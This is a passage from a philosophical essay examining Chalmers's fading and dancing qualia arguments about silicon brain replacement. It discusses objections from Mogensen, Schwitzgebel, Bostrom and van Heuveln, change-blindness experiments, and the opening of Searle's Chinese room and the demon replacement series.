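The analogy with a sentence written in ever fainter pencil is weaker than it looks. The sentence disappears because its marks become too faint to function as letters, whereas Joe's chips continue to function as neurons. A closer comparison would be a pencil sentence that someone replaced with ink one speck at a time, which would keep its meaning throughout. A biological theorist can answer that experience, unlike writing, needs a particular material, but the analogy gives us no reason to believe this. It shows only that if experience does need living neurons, it could end suddenly without first becoming dim.

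### Replacing the visual neurons first

So far, it has not mattered which neurons the surgeons replace first. Mogensen tests his proposal by supposing that they start with all the neurons that encode visual information, and that they have just finished replacing these in Joe. They have not yet replaced the neurons that encode the noise of the crowd and the pain in his head.

Someone who thinks that experience is brain activity might expect Joe to have lost only his visual experience. If he had, Chalmers's argument would work again, because Joe would be conscious and rational, and would be looking straight at the uniforms and describing their colours, while having no visual experience.

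Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe could hear the crowd while having no visual experience, and he does so with a claim he calls *neural holism*. On this view, the parts of a brain-wide pattern that encode particular experiences, such as a sound or a pain, produce those experiences only as parts of an overarching pattern of brain activity that binds them together. Joe's auditory neurons are still firing, but the pattern they belong to also includes the chips that encode vision. Joe has all of Dave's experience, including the colours, if that whole pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it, not even the noise, if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience.

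Mogensen explains why this does not have the absurd implication that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex have no experience. Their non-visual sensory neurons belong to a brain-wide pattern that contains no visual information, and nobody doubts that this pattern is brain activity. Joe's non-visual sensory neurons, by contrast, belong to a pattern that includes visual information, much of it carried by silicon.

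*Phenomenal holism* is the view that any component of your experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. Neural holism follows from this more general view if we identify your total experience with a brain-wide pattern and its components with parts of that pattern. Mogensen compares a component to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The same wave can travel through both, but at every moment it is only a disturbance in whatever it is passing through. Similarly, your headache can continue while the rest of your experience changes, but it always depends on the whole it belongs to at the time.

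Philosophers have used holism to explain the unity of consciousness. When you hear a noise and feel a pain at the same time, you have a single overall experience that includes both, and holism explains why there is always such an experience. Mogensen adds that theories on which consciousness involves sharing information across the whole brain support holism.

This view is harder for a biological theorist to accept than Mogensen suggests. Suppose that Joe has enough living neurons for the whole pattern still to count as brain activity. He then sees the uniforms in full colour, although every part that encodes their colour is a chip. So silicon can carry visual experience, provided that enough neurons nearby are doing something else. And if surgeons then replaced the neurons that encode the noise and the headache, he would eventually stop seeing the colours too, even though the parts that encode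 colour hadn't changed. This is consistent, but many people who think that neurons have a special power to produce experience will not want to accept it.

Chalmers cannot easily exploit this weakness, because he accepts phenomenal holism himself, with some caveats, and defended it with the philosopher Tim Bayne in 2003. Mogensen argues that this leaves him with a dilemma. If he keeps holism, biological theorists can use it to escape the fading qualia argument. If he gives it up because he accepts local theories of visual experience, such as Lamme's, he weakens the introspection premise, because those theories allow experiences that people cannot report.

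Mogensen allows that there may be a way to avoid both horns of the dilemma. Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory, although Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections. Local theories also weaken the premise less than the dilemma requires, because the unreported experiences they allow are mostly ones that people are not attending to. Chalmers can also keep holism while denying that experience is identical to a pattern of brain activity, which he already denies as a dualist. He would then have to persuade biological theorists to deny it too.

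The dilemma does not help every critic of Chalmers. Block, for example, favours a biological theory but is sympathetic to local accounts of visual experience, so he cannot easily adopt Mogensen's holism and has to attack the introspection premise directly.

### Whether there are borderline cases of consciousness

Mogensen's first response also requires that consciousness can have borderline cases. Chalmers, like many philosophers, has the intuition that it cannot. Something is not a borderline case just because we are unsure whether it is conscious. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a 2021 book by Michael Tye, gives the example of earthworms, which move purposefully but have rudimentary nervous systems. We may be unable to tell whether an earthworm is conscious even if there is a definite answer.

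Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there must be cases where whether something is conscious has no definite answer. He sets out four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things, or there are borderline cases. Few people believe either of the first two. Even someone who thinks that electrons are conscious has to say which combinations of particles are also conscious, and so still has to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

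Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line partly because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. If a state is conscious when enough of the brain has access to it, how much is enough? Even the freezing of water, which might seem to be a model for a sharp line, is gradual, and it changes many other properties of the water, such as whether a coin can rest on it. Schwitzgebel finds no such general change at the edge of consciousness in people falling asleep or coming round from an anaesthetic, in developing infants, or across the animal kingdom. If consciousness switched on sharply while little else changed, it would seem to make hardly any difference to what we do.

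A defender of a sharp line might say that the first creature to cross it had only a tiny speck of experience, so we should not expect much else to change. Schwitzgebel asks which creature that could be. A lizard has complicated vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. An animal simple enough to have only a speck of experience would be so low on the scale of complexity that calling it conscious comes close to saying that everything is conscious.

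The usual objection to indeterminate consciousness is that we cannot imagine a borderline case. If we try to imagine being half-conscious, we imagine something hazy or confused, which is already an experience. Schwitzgebel agrees that we cannot imagine a borderline case, but he thinks the demand is unfair, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything. Similarly, someone who looked through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would never see a borderline case of baldness, but only because the filter hid such cases.

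Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, but he denies that whether there is any experience is a matter of degree. It can also be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, but only if there is already an experience.

Simon first claims that every borderline case of a word must have a description that would let a sufficiently competent speaker see why the case is borderline. For "rich", such a description might be "He earns about $200,000 a year". Simon then argues that there could be no such description for "conscious". A purely physical description does not show that a case is borderline, because we can conceive of a *zombie*, a being that fits the description but definitely has no experience. A description of experience does not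 show this either. We can describe someone who hears a sound grow quieter until they are no longer sure they are hearing it, but this is compatible with a definite last moment of hearing.

Schwitzgebel replies that such arguments show at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people understood life poorly and might well have thought that everything was either definitely alive or definitely not. Their word "alive" still referred to something in nature that turned out to have borderline cases. In a 2023 paper, Hall criticises Simon on different grounds, concerning the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge.

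In his 2021 book, Tye argues that consciousness must be vague if it depends on brain states or on how a brain is organised, but that it cannot be vague because we cannot conceive of borderline cases. He resolves this conflict by separating consciousness from a property he calls consciousness*, which all matter has and which is never vague. It can still be vague whether matter with this property is arranged in the right way to make an animal conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that we should reject the conceivability test, and so need not add a new fundamental property to nature to satisfy it.

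Schwitzgebel has the better of this argument, at least for anyone who thinks that experience depends on ordinary biological processes. A sharp line would need some process in the brain that is equally sharp, and nobody has found one. Mogensen makes a similar point when he says that to insist on a sharp line is close to begging the question. "Brain activity" is obviously vague, so someone who thinks that consciousness is a form of brain activity should expect it to be vague too. (An epistemicist need not even accept this much, since on that view both have a sharp boundary in a place we cannot discover.)

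But the case for borderline consciousness does not fully support Mogensen's version of Joe. A frog or a sleeper may be borderline because its brain is doing less than ours do when we are awake, whereas Joe's brain is doing everything that Dave's is. Mogensen asks us to accept that Joe is borderline between having a complete, vivid experience of a basketball game and having no experience at all, only because of what his brain is made of. Schwitzgebel's lizard offers some support, because it might be borderline between having quite detailed visual experience and having none. But Chalmers and the biological theorists disagree about whether material alone could put someone in that position, and examples of simple animals do not settle that disagreement.

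### The same experience, but less of it

*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) had earlier suggested another way Joe's experience could dwindle without his being wrong about it. The quantity of his experience might fall while its quality stayed the same.

He begins with two brains in exactly the same conscious state and argues that they have two experiences, not one. If there were only one, making an exact copy of a brain in agony would add no suffering to the world, so there would be no moral objection to it on those grounds. So there can be more or less of an experience even when it feels the same.

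Bostrom also claims, more surprisingly, that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. Each part gives the correct output with a probability of, say, 0.99. A run of a thousand such steps has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no errors, but suppose every step happens to come out right. If we make the parts less and less reliable, and suppose each time that every step still comes out right, we end up with random devices that produce the right sequence by chance. At that point the computer is not running the program, so there is no experience.

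The experience must disappear somewhere between the reliable computer and the random one. Bostrom concludes that, in between, the whole experience remains but there is less of it. It would be arbitrary for the experience to vanish at an exact level of reliability, and it cannot disappear bit by bit, with the colours going before the sounds, because all the computer's parts become unreliable together. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience. There would then be less pain in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do.

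If Joe's experience faded like this, red would not turn to pink for him and his headache would throb as badly as ever. He would notice no change in quality because there would be none. Bostrom claims only that this undermines one argument for organisational invariance, not that it refutes the principle.

Mogensen objects that Bostrom has not said what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity of experience never changes its quality, Robot still has Dave's experience. If the quality stays the same only until the last step, a vivid experience suddenly vanishes at that step. But Bostrom could answer that the last step removes only a minute quantity of experience, and that Chalmers objects only to large sudden losses. Whether this loss is large depends on whether we measure it by the vividness of the experience or by its quantity.

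A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's example gives no reason to expect the quantity of experience to fall in Joe. It falls in the unreliable computer because the computer's parts stop responding reliably to one another, whereas Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. If running the right program is enough for experience, as Bostrom assumes, Joe should have as much experience as Dave. An opponent of Chalmers would have to add that living neurons contribute to the quantity of an experience and chips do not. They would also have to explain how Joe could have a thousandth of a headache that hurts as much as a whole one. Bostrom mentions that one could instead call it indeterminate whether the unreliable computer is running the program, and treat the fractions as a way of making our concept of a mind more precise. Applied to Joe, this would be close to Mogensen's first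 response.

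## Switching between two circuits: the dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. (A blue experience here means the kind Dave has when he looks at the sky, whatever the person having it calls it.) Chalmers designed his second argument to rule out this possibility.

Repeating the first argument would not be enough. Suppose that Dave and Robot are both looking at a red apple, that Dave sees red and Robot sees blue, and that the people between them see colours in between. Chalmers accepts that these people are no more troubling than Robot. Joe was hard to believe in because his experience had lost the brightness and distinctions he claimed for it, but someone halfway to an inversion need not have lost anything. Suppose the hues form a circle, and each new batch of chips turns it by a few degrees. Everyone in the series then sees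 as many hues as Dave does, and just as brightly. Any two shades that look different to Dave also look different to everyone else.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, make the point more generally. A person's experiences have to fit the way they think and behave, but more than one set of experiences can fit equally well.

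People in the middle of the series may see colours that Dave cannot experience, perhaps because no familiar colour would fit their pattern of similarities and differences. Chalmers finds this odd but not vastly implausible. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that our range of colours is symmetrical enough to invert, which some critics deny.

### Finding Bill

Chalmers therefore compares neighbours in the series. He looks at the points where surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on, which divide the route from Dave to Robot into ten steps. Let d_k be the difference between the experiences at the two ends of step k, measured in *just-noticeable differences*. One of these is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that red and blue lie 100 of them apart. Then

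d_1 + d_2 + … + d_10 ≥ 100

and at least one step must span 10 or more, because ten steps of less than 10 would add up to less than 100. The steps need not be equal. Nine of them might span one difference each and the other 91. The total may also exceed 100, because experience might take a roundabout route from red to blue, say through green.

Chalmers accepts that some differences in experience are too small to notice. If you look at a large painted area whose shade varies subtly, you may be unable to tell whether two parts of it look the same to you. Your experience must sometimes differ even when you can't tell, because otherwise a thousand tiny changes in the paint would leave it the same, and red and blue would look alike. But ten differences too small to notice cannot add up to the difference between red and blue.

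So the series must contain two people whose brains differ by at most a tenth and whose experiences differ enough that someone who had both would notice. Chalmers calls one of them Bill and, for simplicity, takes the other to be Dave, the original person. Bill's brain is the same as Dave's except that a silicon circuit replaces the neurons in one region. When they look at the apple, Dave sees red and Bill sees blue. Bill's experience might be closer to Dave's than that, but any noticeable difference is enough for the argument.

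This simplification matters because the calculation shows that there is a large step somewhere in the series, but not that it comes at the start. If it comes between 40 and 50 per cent, the first member of the pair already has silicon in 40 per cent of his brain, and anyone who distrusts Joe's introspection will distrust this person's too. To run the argument on someone whose brain is otherwise all neurons, Chalmers needs colour experience to depend mainly on one small region, so that the surgeons can begin there. He thinks it may well depend on such a region, and mentions a small area of the visual cortex.

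### The switch

Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so both keep their states up to date, but only one at a time sends signals back, and a switch determines which. Flipping it replaces the neural circuit's outgoing connections with the silicon circuit's effectors.

Before the flip, Dave sees a red apple, and the backup circuit has no effect on the rest of his brain. After the flip, Dave is physically the same as Bill, apart from a neural circuit that no longer affects anything. The surgeons could even destroy that circuit. Since Bill sees blue, Dave must now see blue. If the surgeons leave both circuits in place and flip the switch back and forth, Dave's experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back again.

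But Dave notices nothing. The silicon circuit sends out exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so the rest of his brain carries on as it would have without the switch. He does not flinch, exclaim, or even lose his train of thought. Any such reaction would mean that the two circuits functioned differently, and Chalmers has stipulated that they do not. Dave also could not silently come to believe that his colours had just changed, because nothing in his brain would correspond to that new belief. Chalmers gave the same answer to Searle's story of the trapped patient.

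Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, doubts that the two circuits would stay in the same state. If chance plays a part in what neurons do, the circuits might drift into different states even though they follow the same rules. Similarly, a program might generate a slightly different abstract film each time it runs. Two of these films may each look normal, but a third that alternates between their frames may flicker in a way that neither does. Dave might likewise notice the switching.

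The surgeons could avoid this flicker by copying the active circuit's state into the other circuit just before each flip. If they did not, Dave would notice the same flicker even if both circuits were made of neurons. He would be noticing a jolt in his brain's processing, not a change from red to blue.

### The noticing premise

The argument depends on a premise about change, which Chalmers states as "When one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change". He means it to cover people who are rational and paying attention. The premise is closely related to the introspection premise, but Dave's error is different from Joe's. At any single moment, Dave may describe his experience as well as anyone with inverted colours does, but he wrongly thinks that it has stayed the same.

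Chalmers grants that dancing qualia may be logically possible, though in his view only barely. He compares the idea that they could actually happen to the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago. Noa Latham argued that they are logically impossible, because we can be certain that our experience has not changed radically in the very recent past. Chalmers replied that we cannot be certain of this, just as we cannot be certain that the world is not very new.

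Chalmers warns that denying the noticing premise would undermine everyone's confidence that their own qualia are stable. The atoms in a living brain are constantly moving and being replaced, while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. There was selection pressure to keep those jobs stable, because survival depends on them, but none to keep the underlying details stable. If qualia depended on these details, your colour experiences might be changing all the time. You think they aren't because you would expect to notice, but you can't rely on that expectation if you allow that Dave could miss such a change.

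Chalmers thinks that function is the only principled way to distinguish physical changes that matter to experience from those that do not. But someone who thinks that experience needs living neurons has another principled way to distinguish them. Replacing one carbon atom with another leaves a neuron alive and working by the same chemistry, whereas a silicon chip lacks that chemistry. On this view, switching to a silicon circuit would make Dave's qualia dance, even though replacing carbon atoms in your neurons would not make yours dance.

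The warning still has some force against this view. Its defender would be relying on a theory to say that our colours are stable, whereas the rest of us would say we can see that they are. If a rival theory held that experience depended on a finer chemical detail that did vary from moment to moment, the defender could not refute it by pointing out that nobody notices any variation.

Chalmers also suggests that someone could one day install the switch in him. He knows he would report a constant shade of red, and he thinks the evidence would then be "hard to seriously dispute". He is mistaken, because he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed. As with Joe's report that the uniforms look bright, the report would therefore be no evidence about his experience. He would no doubt be more convinced afterwards, but the experiment would show only that engineers had matched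 the neurons' outputs.

### From vivid to faint and back

The switching argument also works against absent qualia. If experience fades between Dave and Robot, at least one of the ten steps must account for a tenth or more of the loss. Surgeons can install a switch across that step. Each flip then changes the subject's experience from vivid to noticeably fainter, or back again, while he keeps watching the basketball game and notices no change.

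The switch is less useful against sudden loss. If one step takes the subject from rich experience to none, flipping the switch repeatedly turns his whole experience off and on. He would no more notice these blanks than the gaps between frames of experience that Mogensen mentions. The noticing premise covers people who stay conscious while their experience changes, as the subject does in the dancing case, so it does not imply that anyone would notice a blank. Chalmers still has to rely on what he said in the first argument to rule out sudden loss.

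The switch also poses no problem for Mogensen's own proposal that it becomes indeterminate whether the people in the middle have any experience. However we make "conscious" precise, flipping the switch either makes no difference or turns a complete experience on or off, so nobody's experience alternates between vivid and faint.

### Small inversions and large switches

The calculation does not rule out very mild inversions. Suppose that Robot's red differs from Dave's by only nine just-noticeable differences, spread evenly over the ten steps. Each step spans 0.9 of a just-noticeable difference, which is too little for anyone to notice, so we would expect Dave not to notice the switch. Chalmers's own example is an inversion between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with nine shades between them, where nobody can tell neighbouring shades apart.

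Switching a larger part of the brain would close most of this gap. The table shows how the numbers change, still assuming that red and blue are 100 differences apart.

| Share of the brain switched | Steps from Dave to Robot | Red to blue: the largest step spans at least | Inversions that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 | Under 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | Under 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 25 | Under 4 |
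| 50% | 2 | 50 | Under 2 |

If the switch could replace half the brain, the argument would cover almost every possible difference in experience. But disconnecting half of Dave's brain and connecting a different half may bring a new person into existence. The new person would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one, so it would not be strange if he noticed no change. Chalmers thinks the switch might replace as much as 20 or 25 per cent of the brain before this becomes a problem.

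Chalmers closes the gap better by choosing the region carefully. If colour depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons can switch that whole area at once. The entire inversion then happens in one step, and any inversion of at least one just-noticeable difference is large enough to notice.

If some mild inversions still escape the argument, Chalmers is willing to treat them as too slight to be interesting. He adds that it would be odd if changing the material could shift a red by a shade or two but never further. Both answers seem right. Someone who thinks that neurons have a special role in producing experience wants silicon to make a large difference, and a barely visible change in an apple's shade would not support their view.

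### Speed and history

A circuit from a much slower or faster system would not work in Dave's head, since the neurons around it would get its signals at the wrong times. The switch therefore cannot test whether two isomorphs that run at different speeds have the same experience. Chalmers suggests building a version of the other system that runs at Dave's speed and taking the circuit from that. If the switch then makes no difference, the isomorphs' experiences could differ only if changing the speed alters experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else can.

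Someone who shares Godfrey-Smith's view that experience depends on electrical rhythms need not find this arbitrary, because they could say that a brain slowed down a thousandfold has lost the rhythms that matter. This would be a reason to doubt that a very slow isomorph has our experience, but not to doubt that a silicon brain running at normal speed does.

History raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two people are now physically identical, but one grew up in the northern hemisphere and sees red while the other grew up in the southern and sees green. Switching circuits in Dave's head cannot test this possibility, because it does not change where he grew up. Chalmers answers that the past normally affects our experience by leaving traces in our brains. These two people carry the same traces, so their childhoods would have to affect their present experience directly, across the intervening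 years. He sees little reason to believe in such an effect. It would not support the claim that silicon lacks experience either, since that claim is about what a brain is made of now.

### Rewiring both ends

Another objection uses a case in which dancing qualia seem quite believable. Surgeons cross the connections that bring colour signals into the central areas of Dave's brain, so that blue objects now affect those areas as red objects used to, and vice versa. They also rewire the connections leading out of those areas, so that he says and does just what he would have done without the surgery. If he were looking at something red when they made the switch, his experience would almost certainly change from red to blue, although his behaviour would stay the same. According to the objection, if experience can change unnoticed here, it might also do so in the original case.

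Chalmers replies first that the outgoing connections would be extremely hard to rewire. Incoming signals for red and blue might be easy to swap, but the central areas' outgoing signals include retrieved memories and instructions to muscles. No simple reversal turns the output for a blue apple into the output for a red one. To work out the right output, the surgeons would probably need a device that simulated everything the central areas would have done. Dave's behaviour would then depend on the simulation rather than on the areas it had replaced.

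His second, more important reply is that the rewiring preserves Dave's behaviour but not his functional organisation. The central areas are now in different states, so they can support different thoughts. Chalmers imagines that he would notice the change and try to act on it, but would feel as though a "jarring puppeteer" had taken over his movements. This is much like the predicament Searle described, except that here the brain contains something that could correspond to the horrified thoughts. Feedback from the body would soon make things worse, since the central areas would keep receiving signals that the body had not carried out their commands.

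Like Chalmers's reply about crossed wiring from the retina, this reply succeeds because the rewired Dave is not an isomorph of the original.

### One subject or two

Van Heuveln and his co-authors think the argument goes wrong earlier, when it assumes that a single person's experience changes. Their subject, Bob, has a natural visual cortex and a silicon copy of it. They call the whole system of body and brain CarboBob when the natural cortex is connected and SiliBob when the copy is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. When someone flips the switch, one system replaces the other, and the two have different experiences, but it does not follow that either system experiences a difference. Chalmers, they say, has confused the change from one experience to another with the experience of a change.

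The system that sees the apple includes whichever visual cortex is connected, and the rest of Bob's brain cannot see by itself. They suspect the confusion is tempting because we wrongly imagine the visual cortex sending coloured images to an inner observer in the rest of the brain, who watches the colours switch.

William Greenberg made a similar objection in the same year, and Chalmers has replied to both. He agrees that nobody experiences the change as a change, since the set-up guarantees that nobody notices it. His argument requires only that the same person has first one experience and then the other. To keep the person the same, he switches no more than a tenth of the brain, or a twentieth if a tenth seems too much. Replacing a small part of someone's visual cortex seems very unlikely to turn them into somebody else.

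This is a good answer to the charge of equivocation. Van Heuveln and colleagues accept that it would be very implausible for Bob to have dancing qualia and report no change. They avoid that result only by declining to say that CarboBob and SiliBob are the same individual. They argue that one could reasonably identify individuals by either their physical make-up or their organisation, so neither side can appeal to personal identity without begging the question. But hardly anyone who identifies people by their physical make-up thinks that a small change to it, such as losing some visual cortex to a stroke, produces a new person.

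They also describe a version in which each flip destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new SiliBob would be just as he is even if CarboBob had never existed, so he cannot tell that an earlier experience was different. They regard this as equivalent to the original case. It is equivalent with respect to what SiliBob can detect, but not with respect to whether he is the same person as CarboBob, because Chalmers avoids replacing the whole brain.

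### Whether the memory changes too

Van Heuveln and colleagues have a stronger objection, which does not depend on counting people. To notice that an apple has changed colour, you have to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. On Chalmers's own view, experiences are not physical states, so the brain can store only physical traces of the old experience and use them to produce a new experience of remembering. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that people remember a colour by reusing some of the mechanisms in the visual cortex that produced the original experience.

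If the active circuit also determines the colour Bob remembers, the switch changes his memory of the apple along with his experience of it. SiliBob sees blue, and his silicon cortex makes him remember seeing blue a moment ago. CarboBob sees red and remembers red. Neither of them ever has two different colours to compare.

This explains Dave's failure to notice the change better than anything else critics have offered. His ability to compare may be intact, but the switch has also altered what he is comparing the apple with. This could hold even for a sudden change before his eyes, which Chalmers might say is too immediate to involve memory. Seeing a change takes at least a fraction of a second, and the brain must retain something over that time. If the retained experience also depends on the circuit that is now active, it will match the new colour.

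He could respond by choosing a smaller circuit that contributes to seeing colours but not to remembering them. After the flip, Dave would see a blue apple and remember a red one, and would still judge that they matched. He would then be wrong about two experiences he was having at the same time. Whether surgeons could find such a circuit depends on how much circuitry seeing and remembering share.

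A better response removes memory from the case. The visual cortex on the right side of the brain deals with the left half of what you see. Suppose Dave is staring at the middle of a large red wall and the surgeons switch only the circuits on the right. The left half of the wall now looks blue to him and the right half still looks red. He can compare the two colours without remembering anything, because he sees both at once, yet he judges that the whole wall is the same colour. Zuboff's example of a page whose two sides secretly look different works the same way.

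Van Heuveln and colleagues' point about memory does not apply to the wall case, but that case also makes the switch unnecessary. Someone whose right visual cortex had always been silicon would make the same mistake, which, like Joe's, is about present experience. The argument then depends on the introspection premise, so it is open to the same doubts about whether that premise holds for people with silicon in their brains. Unlike Joe's case, it counts against inverted as well as faded experience.

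### Changes that people miss

People often miss large changes in front of them, which psychologists call *change blindness*. Chalmers cites early work on it by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark. In experiments published in 1997, they alternated a photograph with an altered version of it, showing each for about a quarter of a second with a blank screen of less than a tenth of a second in between. Viewers needed about seven alternations on average to find a change to something of central interest in the scene, and about seventeen to find a change to something marginal. Without the blank, they usually saw the change within one or two alternations.

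Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tried something similar outside the laboratory in 1998. An experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. During each conversation, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind the door. About half of the fifteen pedestrians carried on giving directions without noticing that they were talking to someone else.

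In 2020, Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson let people explore real-world scenes in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The researchers then removed the colour from everything except the area around where each person was looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5 per cent of the display was still in colour, and almost a third of the participants noticed nothing odd.

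Chalmers takes such results to show that the switch might invert *unattended* experience. If you are not attending to the edge of your visual field, its colours could change without your noticing, and without making the noticing premise false. An opponent could therefore say that organisation fixes only the experiences you attend to. Chalmers finds this position very unattractive. A red patch at the edge of your vision might look green to you, and it would presumably have to turn back to red whenever you attended to it.

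Schwitzgebel thinks change blindness is a more serious problem for the argument. He argued in 2010 that not all the examples depend on inattention, since the pedestrians were, at least in some sense, attending to the person in front of them. He conceded that it is hard to say exactly what people are attending to in such cases. The pedestrians may have been attending to the conversation and their mental map of the campus, and hardly at all to the experimenter's face.

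It is also unclear whether the participants' experience changed. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, argues that our visual experience is less rich than we think. Only the small central part of the visual field is detailed. If you keep your eyes fixed on one point while a friend holds things up at the edge of your view, you will struggle to identify them or their colours. Our eyes pick up details so quickly wherever we look that we mistake information we could easily get for information we already have. If he is right, the people in headsets may already have had little colour in their peripheral experience, so removing peripheral colour from the display may have changed their experience very little. They would have been wrong about how colourful their experience was, but would not have missed a large change in it.

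Even if experience did change in these experiments, they also differ from Dave's case because viewers can discover the change. A viewer who misses an alteration to a photograph can find it by looking in the right place, and usually cannot help seeing it once someone points it out. Dave would never see the apple change, even if he stared at it and the surgeons told him when to look. Some unnoticed changes also affect what people do afterwards, as priming experiments have found, but the switch has no effect on what Dave does.

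The blank screen is a more useful comparison. When part of a scene changes abruptly, the eyes and brain normally produce a brief signal that draws attention to that part. A blank makes the whole screen change at once, which masks this signal, so people have to search for a difference they would otherwise have seen immediately. Noticing a change therefore depends on a particular kind of signal, and not just on having one experience and then another. The switch produces no such signal because the silicon circuit's outputs match those of the neurons, so on this account it would be surprising if Dave noticed.

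Another illusion, which Jordan Suchow and George Alvarez reported in 2011, supports the same conclusion. When a ring of dots that keep changing colour starts to rotate, the dots seem to stop changing, although their colours change as fast as before. The philosopher Watzl argues from such illusions that the changes we experience are not closely related to changes in our experience itself. If he is right, van Heuveln and his co-authors were right to distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change, although the distinction did not refute Chalmers as they had hoped.

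Schwitzgebel adds that Chalmers built the case so that introspection must fail. He compares Dave to a brain in a vat that receives the signals it would receive if it had a body in an ordinary world. The brain would be wrong about nearly everything around it, but this would not show that its senses, or ours, are defective. Dave's introspection likewise receives the signals it would have received without the switch, so he will miss the change however well his introspection works in normal conditions.

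As with Joe, this explains how the failure would happen if experience depended on material, but gives no independent reason to think it does. The evidence from change blindness is also limited, because none of the experiments involved a large, unmasked change to the colour of something the subject was attending to. The experiments do make the noticing premise look less like an obvious truth about consciousness and more like a fact about how healthy visual systems work, so the premise might not hold when someone interferes with the system.

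### Chalmers's change of mind

In 1996, Chalmers thought this argument was even more convincing against absent qualia than the fading qualia argument. An opponent might bring themselves to accept Joe, but he considered dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so sudden and striking. Mogensen, citing a note in Chalmers's book *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two, but Mogensen does not say why.

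There are good reasons to prefer the later ranking. In the fading qualia argument, Joe is wrong about a headache he has now, so critics cannot blame his memory, and nobody suggests that he is two people. The suddenness of the switch impressed Chalmers in 1996, but it helps his opponents because it requires a comparison between past and present, which the switch itself may corrupt. However, the fading qualia argument has no bearing on inverted qualia. To show that Robot sees the same red as Dave, Chalmers still needs either the switch or something like the half-blue wall.

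## From neurons to demons to slips of paper

In both arguments so far, silicon chips replace neurons. Chalmers thinks the arguments work just as well if the series ends with a single tiny agent writing on billions of slips of paper. He presents this version in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the ninth chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, as a reply to Searle's Chinese room thought experiment.

### The Chinese room

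Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another a list of questions about it. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. If someone asks in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle's answer is as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that it is about a hamburger. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he is running one and understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also draws the broader conclusion that minds must come from biological processes,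 which computers can at best simulate.

Searle holds that no program is enough for consciousness or for *intentionality*, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Chalmers sets intentionality aside, since both sides agree that the claim about consciousness would be damaging enough by itself, and rebuilds the case around experience. In his version, a demon (an imagined agent, with no supernatural powers implied) who speaks only English sits in a black-and-white room. He follows a program by hand and keeps its records on slips of paper, which he erases and rewrites. The room may even control a robot, whose cameras send the demon numbers, and the numbers he sends back control its motors. The program copies the processing of someone who sees red, but the demon sees nothing red, so running the program seems not to be enough for the experience.

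The usual answer is the *systems reply*, that the demon does not understand Chinese or see red but the whole system of demon, rules and paper does. Searle thought that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" could find this plausible. He also complained when the editors of *The Mind's I*, an anthology that reprinted his paper, misquoted his phrase "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". They replied in The New York Review of Books, asking how the two phrases could differ so dramatically. Neither phrase suggests the billions of slips that Chalmers's thought experiment requires.

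The debate stalls here because one side says the system is conscious and the other finds the idea ridiculous. Chalmers thinks a replacement series can restart the debate.

### From a skull full of demons to one

The replacement arguments apply only if the room shares somebody's functional organisation, so Chalmers assumes that its program copies, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple. The arguments do not cover a room that only runs a program for answering questions about stories, because that room would not be anyone's isomorph. Searle was surprised that supporters of artificial intelligence would appeal to a detailed simulation of the brain, since he took them to believe that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. Chalmers answers that a single example is enough. Searle's argument applies to every program, so it fails if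 even one program produces experience when a demon runs it on paper.

The series begins with the speaker's own brain. Tiny demons replace her neurons one at a time. Each demon takes in signals from the neighbouring cells, works out what the missing neuron would have done, and stimulates the next cells accordingly. Eventually her skull contains billions of demons and no neurons, a system that resembles the population of China case on a smaller scale. If the demons would not fit in the skull, they could work from outside it by radio.

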